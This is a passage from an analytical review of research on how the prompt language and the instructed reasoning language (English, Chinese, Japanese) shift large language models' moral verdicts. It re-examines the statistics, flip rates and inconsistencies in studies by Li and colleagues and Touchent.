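After correction for wording, one model's judgments in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. The models were thus fairly consistent across languages, and the choice of model mattered somewhat more than the choice of language. The gap was wider on acceptable and contested stories and disappeared on clear violations, which every model condemned.

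### Which languages changed?

Suppose an experiment uses good translations, balanced wordings and a baseline for paraphrases, and still finds that a model's verdicts differ between English and Hindi prompts. If the model reasoned in English about the English prompts, what the difference means depends on which language it reasoned in about the Hindi ones. That may also have been English, since models often reason in English about questions in other languages.

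| Reasoning about the Hindi prompt | Comparison with English/English | If the verdicts differ | If the verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | Hindi/English | The input language, including any translation error, made the difference. Reasoning in Hindi remains untested. | The input language made no difference. Reasoning in Hindi could still make one. |
| In Hindi | Hindi/Hindi | The input language, the reasoning language or the combination made the difference. | Neither language matters, or their effects cancel. |
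| No written reasoning | Hindi, with an immediate answer | The input language changed an immediate answer. | The input language did not change an immediate answer. |
| Unrecorded or mixed | Unknown | Language made a difference somewhere. | Little follows about either language. |

The study by Jin and colleagues belongs in the third row. The study by Farid and colleagues belongs in the second, because they wrote every prompt in the language under test so that the model would "think" in it, and had it write out step-by-step reasoning before its decision. Their Hindi scores therefore combine any losses from reading Hindi with any losses from reasoning in it. Jeripity Venkata's audit belongs in the last row because there is no mention of reasoning traces in its methods. The forum post belongs there too, because its author reports only scores.

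Results from Gemini 2.5 Flash are a reason to take the last row seriously. Powdthavee and Jeripity Venkata each tested the model with Chinese prompts, and it is one of the two models that did not reason in Chinese when Li and colleagues told them to. If it wrote a reasoning trace in the first two studies, the trace was probably in another language. Its results would then belong in the first row, although a reader could easily mistake them for evidence about reasoning in Chinese.

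Comparisons between models are also misleading if the experimenter doesn't record which language each model reasons in. Suppose, for illustration, that switching the prompt from English to Hindi flips 3 verdicts in 100 when a model reasons in English, and that reasoning in Hindi flips 10 more. A model that always reasons in English would show 3 flips per 100, one that reasons in Hindi on 30% of the prompts would show 6, and one that always reasons in Hindi would show 13. The first model would look the most consistent across languages, although all three are equally sensitive to the language they reason in.

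The share h also depends on how a developer trains the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, treats an English trace as a defect in a model meant for Greek users. Training that removes the defect would move the model from the first row of the table to the second. Its Greek verdicts might change as a result, and comparing verdicts on Greek and English prompts before and after the training would show the change but not its cause.

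For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a difference in verdicts comes from the prompt language or the language the model reasons in. Someone who asks a chatbot in Arabic about a family quarrel gets the combined effect of both. A company that wants to know whether Arabic speakers get harsher verdicts than English speakers should compare verdicts in the two languages under the product's normal settings. Prompt-language studies are well suited to this question, provided they also measure how much verdicts vary within each language.

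To find the cause, an experimenter could record the traces and compare the Hindi dilemmas that the model reasoned about in Hindi with those it reasoned about in English. This would be an improvement, but the model would have sorted the dilemmas into the two groups. Models switch languages more on harder problems, for example, and verdicts may flip most easily on hard dilemmas, so a difference between the groups could come from the dilemmas themselves. To rule this out, the experimenter has to set the reasoning language separately from the input language on the same dilemmas, as Li and colleagues did.

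## Judging the same dilemmas with input and reasoning language varied separately

In a study posted in January 2026 and later revised, Li and colleagues put 1,895 moral dilemmas to nine reasoning models in every combination of English or Chinese input with English or Chinese reasoning. Their main result is that changing the reasoning language changes the percentage of "wrong" verdicts about twice as much as changing the input language does. Most of that result holds up, but some of the published figures can't be right, and counting the same verdicts another way shows about equal effects for input language and reasoning language.

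### Two sets of dilemmas, four conditions

The first set is the 847 Reddit posts, with the readers' 53.6% as the human baseline. The second contains 1,048 dilemmas from CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark of multiple-choice moral questions. Li and colleagues kept the questions with a clear moral conflict and rewrote them as first-person stories that end, like the Reddit posts, by asking whether the author was in the wrong. They converted the benchmark's "right choice" labels into "wrong" and "not wrong", which gave a human baseline of 50% that reflects the benchmark's annotators rather than a crowd of voters.

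DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese stories into English. Both models were also among the judges. The Reddit posts are mostly about families, and the Chinese stories are mostly about workplaces and civic life. A difference in results between the two sets could therefore come from subject or origin, so comparisons within one set are cleaner.

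The model had to judge whether each story's author had acted wrongly or reasonably. The system prompt for Chinese reasoning begins "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", and the one for English is the same with the language changed. Some models often did not follow the instruction to reason in English about Chinese stories, so the condition labels give the language the model was told to reason in, which may differ from the one it used.

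Li and colleagues discarded failed, malformed or missing answers, which left 762 to 847 verdicts per condition on the Reddit set and 994 to 1,048 on the Chinese set. Nine models completed all four conditions. They tested four others only in the matched conditions: Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which would not reason in Chinese, and Kimi-K2 and Llama 4 Maverick, which produce no separate reasoning trace.

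With English input and English reasoning, 12 of the 13 models blamed the Reddit authors less often than the readers had, with an average blame rate of 39.6%. On the Chinese set, all 13 fell below the baseline, at around 30%.

In one Reddit case, a couple took in the wife's sister and brother-in-law, who had lost their apartment because of their child's medical debts, and asked them to stop showering together. Under English/English, a model blamed the poster for restricting exhausted guests over something private and harmless. Under Chinese/Chinese, the verdict flipped, on the grounds that homeowners may set basic rules. Li and colleagues present this and two similar cases as examples of the effect of reasoning language, but the pairs they print compare only the matched conditions, where the input language changes too.

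### Computing the two effects

Li and colleagues measure the effect of the reasoning language by switching it between English and Chinese while keeping the language of the stories fixed. They find how much the percentage of "wrong" verdicts changes for the English stories and for the Chinese stories, then average the sizes of the two changes. They measure the effect of the input language in the same way, switching the language of the stories while keeping the reasoning language fixed.

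Reasoning effect = ½ ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

Input effect = ½ ( |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| )

The vertical bars discard the sign, so a model that becomes 10 points harsher on one set of stories and 10 points more lenient on the other has an effect of 10, not zero.

Ernie, a 21-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baidu, is the clearest example. On the Reddit set, it judged the author wrong in more than half of cases when told to reason in English and in about a third when told to reason in Chinese, whichever language the input was in. The rates were 54.9% under EN/EN, 33.7% under EN/CN, 57.4% under CN/EN and 30.9% under CN/CN. Its reasoning effect is the average of 21.2 and 26.5, or 23.9 points, and its input effect is the average of 2.5 and 2.8, or 2.7 points.

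Li and colleagues report that, averaged over the nine models, the effect on the Reddit set was 7.16 percentage points for reasoning language and 3.46 for input language. On the Chinese set, the effects were 6.88 and 3.34 points. The effect of reasoning language was about twice that of input language on both sets. Their abstract describes this as twice the variance, but the figures are average shifts in percentage points.

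They also fitted a regression to the individual verdicts, which keeps the direction of each shift:

logit P(wrong) = β₀ + β₁ · (Chinese story) + β₂ · (Chinese reasoning) + β₃ · (both) + a constant for each model

Reasoning in Chinese made the models more lenient, with log-odds coefficients of −0.035 on the Reddit set and −0.054 on the Chinese set (both p < 0.001). Reading the stories in Chinese had no significant overall effect, with coefficients of −0.004 and +0.020 on the same sets. Some models became harsher and others more lenient, and these changes cancelled out.

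The coefficients look too small if they are on a logit scale, where −0.054 would lower a 33% rate by only about 1.2 points. In the published verdict rates for the Chinese set, Chinese reasoning lowered the average by 5.7 points when the stories were in English. The coefficients fit these rates much better as plain changes in probability, since −0.054 would then mean a drop of 5.4 points. The direction of the result is the same either way.

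The p-values also need some caution because the regression gives each model its own overall severity but assumes that Chinese reasoning affects them all equally. The effect clearly varies, since Ernie's shift on the Reddit set was over 20 points, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was under 3 for either language. When the analysis let the effects differ, sensitivity to the reasoning language varied between models about six times as much as sensitivity to the input language. The thousands of verdicts establish that these nine models became more lenient on average, but nine is a small sample for predicting how another model would behave.

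### Counting flips instead of net shifts

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net shift, so counting flips can rank the effects of input and reasoning language differently than comparing net shifts does. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas in English and condemns the author in 55 of them. The table shows what might happen if only the input or only the reasoning changed to Chinese, with numbers close to Ernie's on the Reddit set.

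| Changed to Chinese | From "wrong" to "not wrong" | From "not wrong" to "wrong" | Flips | "Wrong" verdicts afterwards | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 13 | 15 | 28 | 57 | +2 |
| Reasoning only | 28 | 4 | 32 | 31 | −24 |

The reasoning language shifts the overall balance of verdicts twelve times as much as the input language does, but it flips only slightly more individual verdicts. Writing the story in Chinese would still change the answer for 28 people who asked about their own quarrel.

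Li and colleagues' flip rates follow this pattern across the nine models. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped when the input language changed, when the reasoning language changed, and when both changed (EN/EN against CN/CN). GLM-4.6 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu, Nemotron from Nvidia, Magistral from Mistral, and Grok 4 from xAI. GPT-OSS is a small open model from OpenAI.

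| Model | Reddit: input | Reddit: reasoning | Reddit: both | Chinese set: input | Chinese set: reasoning | Chinese set: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 28.0 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 27.2 |
| Nemotron | 22.8 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen | 21.2 | 19.4 | 23.4 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS | 19.8 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| Magistral | 16.6 | 17.2 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 16.7 | 22.5 |
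| GLM | 15.8 | 13.3 | 16.2 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Grok | 14.8 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 14.9 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Claude | 13.3 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| Average | 18.3 | 17.8 | 21.0 | 16.1 | 13.1 | 18.2 |

On the Reddit set, changing the input language flips almost as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese set, the input language flips more, and Ernie is the only model for which the reasoning language flips more. The two-to-one ratio therefore describes the severity of the judgments. The input language matters at least as much as the reasoning language for how often an individual user's verdict changes.

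Both counts can be true because most of the flips caused by the reasoning language go one way. In a paired count across eight models on the Reddit set, with the story language held fixed, changing the reasoning language flipped 2,518 of 13,017 verdicts. Of those, 1,710 were "wrong" under English reasoning and "not wrong" under Chinese, while 808 went the other way, a net shift of 6.9 points towards leniency under Chinese reasoning. Random verdicts from confusion would have pulled the share of "wrong" verdicts towards half, but that share started below half and fell further.

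### Sorting the models into classes

Li and colleagues use the flips to sort models into four classes, meant as guidance for companies that deploy them. They divide each model's reasoning flips by its input flips and call the model balanced if the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. A model above that range depends mainly on the reasoning language, and a model below it depends mainly on the input language. No model is above 1.2 on either set, so by this measure none of the nine depends mainly on the language it reasons in. The highest ratio is Ernie's 1.15 on the Reddit posts.

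A model's class depends on whether its highest flip rate across the two sets reaches 21%, the median of the nine, and whether its ratio stays in the same band on both sets.

| | Same band on both sets | Band changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flips | Coherent: DeepSeek | Context-sensitive: Claude, Grok, GLM |
| More flips | Unstable: Ernie, Qwen, Nemotron, Magistral | Volatile: GPT-OSS |

Four models change band, all from balanced on the Reddit posts to input-dominated on the Chinese stories. Li and colleagues call this a hidden dependence on context, because a test on one set would have missed it. However, the classes depend heavily on where the boundaries are set. GLM changes band when its ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.73, while DeepSeek's ratio falls further, from 1.13 to 0.86, and stays in the same band. GPT-OSS is the only model classed as volatile because its flip rate of 21.0% is exactly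 the median, and a median puts about half of any group of models on each side. Li and colleagues describe the thresholds as illustrative, and the classes are best treated the same way. The drop in the ratio on the Chinese set is more dependable, since it occurs in eight of the nine models and Qwen's ratio rises only from 0.92 to 1.00.

### Verdict rates that do not add up

The study also reports the percentage of "wrong" verdicts for each model in each condition, but recomputing the headline averages from these percentages gives different results. The table gives the reported rates for the Reddit set and the two effects calculated from them with the formulas.

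| Model | EN/EN | EN/CN | CN/EN | CN/CN | Reasoning effect | Input effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 54.9 | 33.7 | 57.4 | 30.9 | 23.9 | 2.7 |
| Grok | 34.4 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 28.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 33.0 | 47.2 | 39.3 | 28.8 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Magistral | 46.3 | 29.9 | 46.5 | 38.5 | 12.2 | 4.4 |
| GLM | 35.3 | 47.5 | 48.7 | 40.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek | 43.4 | 30.3 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 9.7 | 3.5 |
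| Qwen | 37.1 | 34.6 | 38.8 | 24.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Nemotron | 27.5 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 21.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude | 42.7 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Average | | | | | 11.3 | 7.2 |

The averages are 11.3 and 7.2 points, compared with the reported 7.16 and 3.46. On the Chinese set, the averages calculated from the printed rates are 6.2 and 2.0 points, compared with the reported 6.88 and 3.34.

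According to these figures, Grok, GPT-OSS and GLM judged English stories much more harshly when told to reason in Chinese, while the other six models became more lenient or hardly changed. Grok, GPT-OSS and GLM also each have identical reasoning and input effects. This happens whenever both mismatched conditions have higher rates than both matched ones, because each formula then reduces to half the difference between the mismatched total and the matched total. For Grok, both effects are ½ (53.6 + 48.4 − 34.4 − 28.8), or 19.4.

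There are several reasons to doubt the apparent pattern that these models judge more severely whenever the story and the reasoning are in different languages. The clearest is that Grok's figures contradict each other. A net shift can't exceed the share of verdicts that flipped, but on the Reddit set Grok's reasoning flip rate is 12.0% and its printed rates move by more than 19 points. Missing verdicts could distort the comparison a little, but not plausibly by that much. Grok's rate under EN/CN, 53.6%, is also identical to the decimal to the human baseline, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

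On the Chinese set, the same three models become more lenient when told to reason in Chinese, as most of the others do. The regression is also inconsistent with the Reddit rates. Averaged over the nine models, the rates imply that Chinese reasoning lowered condemnation by 1.2 points on English stories and 11.0 points on Chinese ones. A gap that wide should produce a strong interaction between input language and reasoning language, but the regression's interaction term is −0.020 (p = 0.49).

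In the revised version's comparison of translators, the reasoning effects for Grok, GPT-OSS and GLM are only 2.8 to 3.8 points. Substituting the comparison's values for those three models brings the Reddit averages to about 7.7 and 3.5, close to the headline figures. Most likely, then, Li and colleagues computed the headline figures from sound data and some of the printed rates are wrong. The error was already in the first version of the paper, which has the same rates for Grok beside the same flip rate. The smaller discrepancy on the Chinese set has no such obvious source.

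On the Reddit set, excluding the three suspect models, the average effect is 10.0 points for the reasoning language and 3.8 for the input language. Ernie accounts for much of that gap, but the other five models still average 7.2 points for reasoning and 4.0 for input. On the Chinese set, the reasoning effect is larger than the input effect in all nine models, and the averages without Ernie are 5.2 points for reasoning and 2.1 for input.

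The direction is nearly as consistent. Reasoning in Chinese produced a lower rate of "wrong" verdicts than reasoning in English in 30 of 36 comparisons, four for each model (one per story language in each set). Three of the six exceptions are the suspect EN/CN rates. In the other three, when reasoning in Chinese, Claude was 1.4 points harsher on Chinese versions of the Reddit posts, and Nemotron was harsher on the Chinese set in both story languages, by 4.8 and 12.1 points.

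The reasoning language changed the severity of verdicts more than the input language did, and reasoning in Chinese usually made them more lenient. The factor of two between these effects is much less certain. It could be 1.6 based on the printed Reddit rates or 3 based on the printed Chinese ones, and it depends on which models are included.

### What would have flipped anyway

Li and colleagues generated each verdict once. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and they set it to zero so that the software always picked the most probable one. They treat the results as deterministic and therefore free of random variation.

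That is too confident. They reached all the models through commercial services, where small rounding differences between servers can change a token even at zero temperature, and one changed token can alter the rest of a long trace. Even if a verdict is perfectly repeatable, the model may be almost evenly balanced on the dilemma, so that any change to the prompt may tip it, including changes unrelated to language. The confidence intervals that Li and colleagues give for their flip rates, about 3.6 points wide, come from resampling the dilemmas, so they measure how much the result depends on which stories were in the set, not how often the same story would get the same verdict twice.

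*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* provides the kind of baseline that is missing. It ran four models three times on each of 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0.4. The three verdicts were not all the same in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5 72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, an average of 8.3%. If two of the three runs usually agreed in those cases, two randomly chosen runs would differ in about two-thirds of them, or 5.5% of all dilemmas.

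A rate of 5.5% would account for almost a third of the flip rates of about 18% that Li and colleagues found on Reddit posts. This comparison is rough because the earlier models ran at a higher temperature and chose among five verdicts instead of two, which creates more ways to disagree. Reasoning models with long traces may also be less steady than the four earlier models.

Changes with no moral content flipped far more verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. These figures come from four models judging 100 unaltered posts, again with five possible verdicts, and are as large as the effect of changing a language.

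Nemotron's flips look very much like general instability. On the Reddit dilemmas, it flipped 22.8% of verdicts when the input language changed, 23.0% when the reasoning language changed and 22.6% when both did. A model that decided 46% of the dilemmas by coin toss and always gave the same verdict on the rest would flip at about the same rate, because any two conditions would differ on about half of the coin-toss cases, or 23% of the total, whichever language changed.

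Li and colleagues also claim that about half of the unstable Reddit dilemmas are "doubly vulnerable", meaning that changing either language alone is enough to flip the verdict. They estimated this share instead of counting the cases. They first calculated how many verdicts would flip if the two languages acted independently, which for Nemotron is 22.9 + 23.0 − 5.3, or about 40.6%. They then subtracted the 22.6% that flipped when both languages changed and divided the remainder by 22.6, which gives 80%. This suggests that the same dilemmas flip under either change, but toss-ups, whose verdicts vary between runs even in the same language, would produce the same result without any vulnerability to language. Because Li and colleagues released every verdict, someone could count the cases directly, but only new runs could show which were toss-ups.

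Random flips distort the net shifts much less, because they go in both directions and partly cancel. If 152 of 847 verdicts (18%) flip, each equally likely to go either way, the net shift has a standard deviation of √152, about 12 verdicts, or 1.5 percentage points. Ernie's 24-point shift is far larger than that, while Claude's shifts of 2 or 3 points are closer to it. Because the formulas discard signs, random flips at this rate would produce an apparent effect of about 1.2 points on average, so part of the reported input effect of 3.4 may be noise. Subtracting that noise from the input and reasoning effects would make the reasoning language look relatively more important.

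The remedy is to run every condition at least twice. The flip rate between two identical runs is the chance rate, and only flips above that rate are evidence about language. A second run would have doubled the roughly 68,000 verdicts that the four conditions required. Li and colleagues put the cost of all their experiments at no more than $2,000.

### A nuclear launch in English and Japanese

A second experiment from 2026 varies input and reasoning language separately and does repeat its runs, but it tests only one decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) has models advise a fictional nation called Alpha in a board game over a scarce resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Nine rounds of escalation are fixed in advance, and in the tenth and final round the model picks a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). A launch destroys the opponent, cannot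 provoke retaliation and guarantees a win. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

For the crossed design, Touchent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a scenario in which Alpha already controls 55% of the resource and its opponent 10%, so Alpha will win without launching. Touchent gave the prompt in English or Japanese and added an instruction to do all thinking and analysis in one of those languages. Each of the four combinations ran 30 times.

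| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The formulas of Li and colleagues give a reasoning effect of ½ (56 + 73) = 64.5 points and an input effect of ½ (13 + 30) = 21.5 points. The reasoning effect is three times as large, in the same direction as the English–Chinese result but with much larger shifts. Choosing a move in a game is a decision that many people would make on moral grounds, though it is not quite a verdict about right and wrong.

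Touchent concludes that the instructed reasoning language, and not the input language, drives the effect. The evidence for an effect of reasoning language is strong, but the claim that input language has no effect goes too far. The fall from 93% to 80% is not statistically significant with 30 runs, but when the model was told to reason in Japanese, changing the prompt from English to Japanese lowered launches from 11 runs to 2. Fisher's exact test, which Touchent also uses, gives p of about 0.01 for that difference.

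The instruction to think in a particular language also affected the results. The same English prompt led to a launch in 40% of runs without the instruction and 93% with an instruction to think in English, almost as large a change as switching the instructed language to Japanese. The four conditions can still be compared fairly because all of them contain the instruction, but the EN/EN condition in such an experiment does not show how the model ordinarily behaves in English. The same is true of the English verdicts in the study by Li and colleagues, which also included a language instruction in every condition.

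The uninstructed English result also shows that a single run reveals little. If a model launches 40% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. An experimenter who compared one run in each language would therefore often find a difference even if language had no effect.

Touchent also tried translated prompts on nine models, without any instruction about reasoning. In the same scenario, Japanese prompts lowered launches from 53% to 13% in Gemini Pro 3.1. Four others, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and scenario, which left little room for language to change the result. Measured sensitivity to language therefore depends on how strongly a model already favors one choice, and a model can appear consistent across languages only because the question it was given strongly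 favored one answer.

Researchers have varied input and reasoning language separately more widely on questions with an answer key. For moral choices, these two experiments cover English with Chinese and English with Japanese, and only the English–Chinese experiment uses more than one dilemma. Neither can show whether an effect is specific to Chinese or Japanese or would appear with any language other than English. Testing that would require a third language in the same design.

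## Why the verdict moves with the reasoning language

When Li and colleagues told models to reason in Chinese instead of English, most condemned fewer people. The models may have become more forgiving in general, or they may have given some moral considerations more weight and others less. Either way, the reasoning language may not be the cause, because the instruction that set it also changed other things.

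### Severity and priorities

To find out what changed, Li and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. Their version has six: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Five language models read every story and scored how far each concern guided its author, from +2 for a main principle to −2 for one the author acted against, and the researchers kept the median. They split authority into family and society, because the two sets of stories mostly involve different kinds. A logistic regression then predicted each model's verdicts from the seven scores:

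log [P(wrong) / (1 − P(wrong))] = β₀ + Σ β_d · score_d

The intercept β₀ gives the verdict on a story that scores zero on every concern, so it measures severity. Each weight β_d shows how the verdict changes with the score for one concern. For Claude Sonnet 4, with English stories and English reasoning, the intercept was −0.316 and the weight for care was −1.022. With the other scores at zero, the regression predicts that Claude condemns 42% of authors when care plays no part, 9% when care is the author's main principle and 85% when the author acts against it.

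Li and colleagues fitted this regression separately for each model and condition, ranked the seven weights and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Swapping about three pairs of neighbouring weights would lower the correlation by the same amount. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep their moral priorities in Chinese but apply them more leniently.

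Ernie fits this account best. Its intercept on English stories was +0.218 when it reasoned in English and −0.729 when it reasoned in Chinese. This difference lowers the predicted condemnation rate on a neutral story from 55% to 33%. Ernie's actual condemnation rates on the Reddit posts were 54.9% and 33.7%.

The evidence for the other models is less consistent. On the Reddit posts, Li and colleagues report that changing the reasoning language moved the intercept by 0.36 on average, while changing the input language moved it by 0.18. The intercepts they list for each model also give 0.36 for the reasoning language, but 0.37 for the input language. The discrepancy probably comes from the intercepts for Chinese stories with English reasoning, which imply that DeepSeek condemned about 26% of authors and Qwen about 21%, while the listed verdict rates are 37.5% and 38.8%.

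The correlation of 0.88 is also less impressive than it looks, because Care almost certainly keeps the same place in every ranking. It has by far the strongest weight in every model and condition for which the paper lists weights. If the other six weights were ordered at random, the correlation would still average about 0.38. The observed figure is well above that, so the order does hold up, at least as measured by these seven scores.

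Li and colleagues' illustrative cases are harder to reconcile with unchanged priorities, because the English and Chinese explanations seem to differ in more than severity. In one case, a woman learns from her husband's background check that her brother has a secret daughter outside his marriage, and she tells their parents. Under English/English, a model condemned her for violating her brother's privacy. Under Chinese/Chinese, it excused her because she had acted out of concern for family truth and responsibility. In another, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. The English verdict was that this was censorship, while the Chinese verdict excused it on the grounds that social media management in China emphasizes a clean cyberspace.

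Li and colleagues write in their discussion that models "do not adopt a different moral framework in Chinese", but in their conclusion that reasoning language "activates genuinely different moral frameworks on identical facts". The two statements can be partly reconciled. The regression averages over hundreds of stories, while they picked the cases because the verdict flipped and the foundation scores changed a lot. The regression also uses scores for the story's author, not for the reasons the model gives. If a model condemned the sister for breaching privacy in English and excused her for honouring family duty in Chinese, the regression would show only that the verdict had changed.

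The cases also have weaknesses because they compare only the matched conditions. For the sister, the loyalty score fell from +2 in English to −1 in Chinese, but the scoring models read the English and Chinese versions of each story separately, so the change probably reflects how they read the translation, not how the judging model reasoned.

Of the 2,518 flips on the Reddit posts, 808 were towards a harsher verdict under Chinese reasoning. A change in severity alone would push every verdict the same way. If 5.5% of verdicts differ between identical runs, the rough rate estimated earlier, chance would produce about 360 of those 808. The remaining 450 or so could come from changed priorities, or from models being less consistent than the estimate assumes. Bilingual readers could help settle which by reading the explanations from flipped pairs and recording which consideration decided each verdict.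 For now, greater leniency accounts for most of the net shift, and some change of priorities in individual cases remains plausible.

### What else the instruction changes

The instruction that set the reasoning language also set a persona (a native speaker of Chinese) and the output language. A model playing a Chinese person might judge more leniently whatever language it reasoned in.

Li and colleagues tested this on 30 stories, half from each set, with three models. Each model judged the stories with a standard English prompt, with the usual Chinese instruction, and with an instruction to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the ethical principles it would use in English. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from those under the English prompt. The last column gives the difference as a number of stories, calculated from the number of valid answers that the percentages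 imply.

| Model | Usual Chinese instruction | Chinese, with English moral standards | Flips avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 50.0 | 36.7 | 4 of 15 |
| Qwen | 28.6 | 25.0 | 1 of 8 |
| Claude | 11.5 | 7.7 | 1 of 3 |

The paper classes Qwen's language effect as genuine and those of Ernie and Claude as mixed, but the difference between Qwen and Claude rests on one story each. The English prompt also ran only once, so some of these flips would probably have appeared in a second English run. The third instruction asked for an answer in Chinese without mentioning the language of thought. Some of the models may therefore have gone back to reasoning in English, in which case the control changed the reasoning language it was meant to hold fixed.

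Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation by pointing out that Ernie's verdicts still flip often when the story changes language while the reasoning stays in Chinese. This shows the language of the story matters, but it is not evidence about why the two instructions produce different verdicts.

Better evidence comes from cases where models ignored the instruction. Models almost always complied when they were told to reason in Chinese about English stories. When they were told to reason in English about Chinese stories, six models complied at least 94% of the time, DeepSeek 74% and Grok 73%. Ernie complied in 37% of cases on the translated Reddit posts and in none on the Chinese set.

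Ernie, the model with the largest effect in the study, changed its verdicts with the instruction even when it kept reasoning in Chinese. On the Chinese set, where every trace was in Chinese, it condemned 43.6% of authors when the instruction asked for English and 31.5% when it asked for Chinese. On the translated Reddit posts, the rates were 57.4% and 30.9%. Ernie did switch to English on 37% of those stories, but if the 26.5-point gap came only from them, their condemnation rate would have to differ by about 72 points between the two conditions, which is hard to believe. The supposed nationality or the language of the output may be responsible.

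Grouping the models by compliance supports this reading. Among the six that complied, the reasoning effect averaged 5.17 points and the input effect 3.54, a ratio of 1.46. Among Ernie, DeepSeek and Grok, which did not, the averages were 10.71 and 3.13, a ratio of 3.42. Non-compliance should have reduced the measured reasoning effect, since a model that always reasons in Chinese has no reasoning effect to measure on Chinese stories. Li and colleagues correctly point out that the reasoning effect is larger than the input effect in both groups, but the lower ratio is the better estimate of the reasoning language's influence.

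The four models tested only in the matched conditions give some idea of what happens without a Chinese trace. All four received the Chinese stories and the Chinese instruction. The table shows the average change in the percentage of "wrong" verdicts from English/English to Chinese/Chinese, calculated from the published rates.

| Models | Reddit posts | Chinese set |
|---|---|---|
| The nine with traces in Chinese | −7.2 | −3.3 |
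| Kimi-K2 and Llama 4 Maverick | −11.3 | −5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini | +5.8 | −3.8 |

Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick write no reasoning trace and had to give the verdict before the explanation, yet they became more lenient by at least as much as the models that reasoned in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini also became more lenient on the Chinese set, but harsher on the Reddit posts. Each group has two models, and the story language changed as well, so these figures cannot establish a cause. But they show that a model can become more lenient in Chinese without writing a Chinese trace.

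The answer language is the least explored of these possibilities. Although the verdict comes before the explanation, a model that must answer in Chinese may give a verdict that suits a Chinese reader, just as it might adopt a persona. An experimenter could separate the three by omitting the native-speaker phrase and setting the languages of the trace and the answer independently, for example with an English prefill followed by an answer in Chinese. Touchent's nuclear game partly does this, because its instruction asked for thinking and analysis in Japanese without assigning a nationality, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched far less often. A persona is therefore not necessary for a large effect, at least in that one decision.

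### Shorter traces and other translations

The Chinese traces were much shorter than the English ones, with a median of about a quarter as many characters. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may be more lenient in Chinese because it deliberates less. They also found that lenient verdicts tend to come with shorter explanations.

Much of the difference in length is probably due to the script. The word "responsibility" has 14 letters, and its usual Chinese equivalent, 责任, has two characters. A faithful Chinese translation of an English text often needs only a quarter to a third as many characters, so a ratio of 0.25 could reflect nearly the same amount of reasoning. Leniency may also cause short explanations, rather than the reverse, because a model that condemns someone has to list what the person did wrong. Tam and colleagues found that a small model checked its own work on mathematics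 problems slightly more often in Chinese than in English.

Counting characters can't settle whether the length of deliberation affects the verdict. An experimenter could instead count the separate considerations in each trace, or compare short and long Chinese traces about the same story. If the short traces were more lenient, length would be a plausible explanation.

Translation could also have made the models more lenient. It can't explain the whole reasoning effect, because one of the two comparisons behind that effect uses the original English posts in both conditions, but it could distort the other comparison and the input effect. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese under instructions to sound natural and adapt cultural references. YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and a text message became a WeChat link. In another post, a sister-in-law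 who lives at home while her mother pays many of her bills became a woman of around sixty who "lies flat", Chinese slang for opting out of effort. A reader could easily judge the woman in the translation more harshly.

Li and colleagues therefore reran all four conditions on the Reddit posts, using Google Translate instead of DeepSeek for the translations. Eight models completed the test. The average reasoning effect was 7.79 points and the average input effect was 3.35, a ratio of 2.33. With the original translations, the ratio for the same models and posts was 2.52. So the larger average effect of reasoning does not depend on DeepSeek's translations.

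The averages again combine two different groups of models. The ratio is 3.75 for DeepSeek, 4.16 for Ernie and 9.68 for Nemotron. For the other five models, the two effects are nearly equal, averaging 3.27 points for reasoning and 3.30 for input. Leaving out only Ernie lowers the overall ratio to about 1.7.

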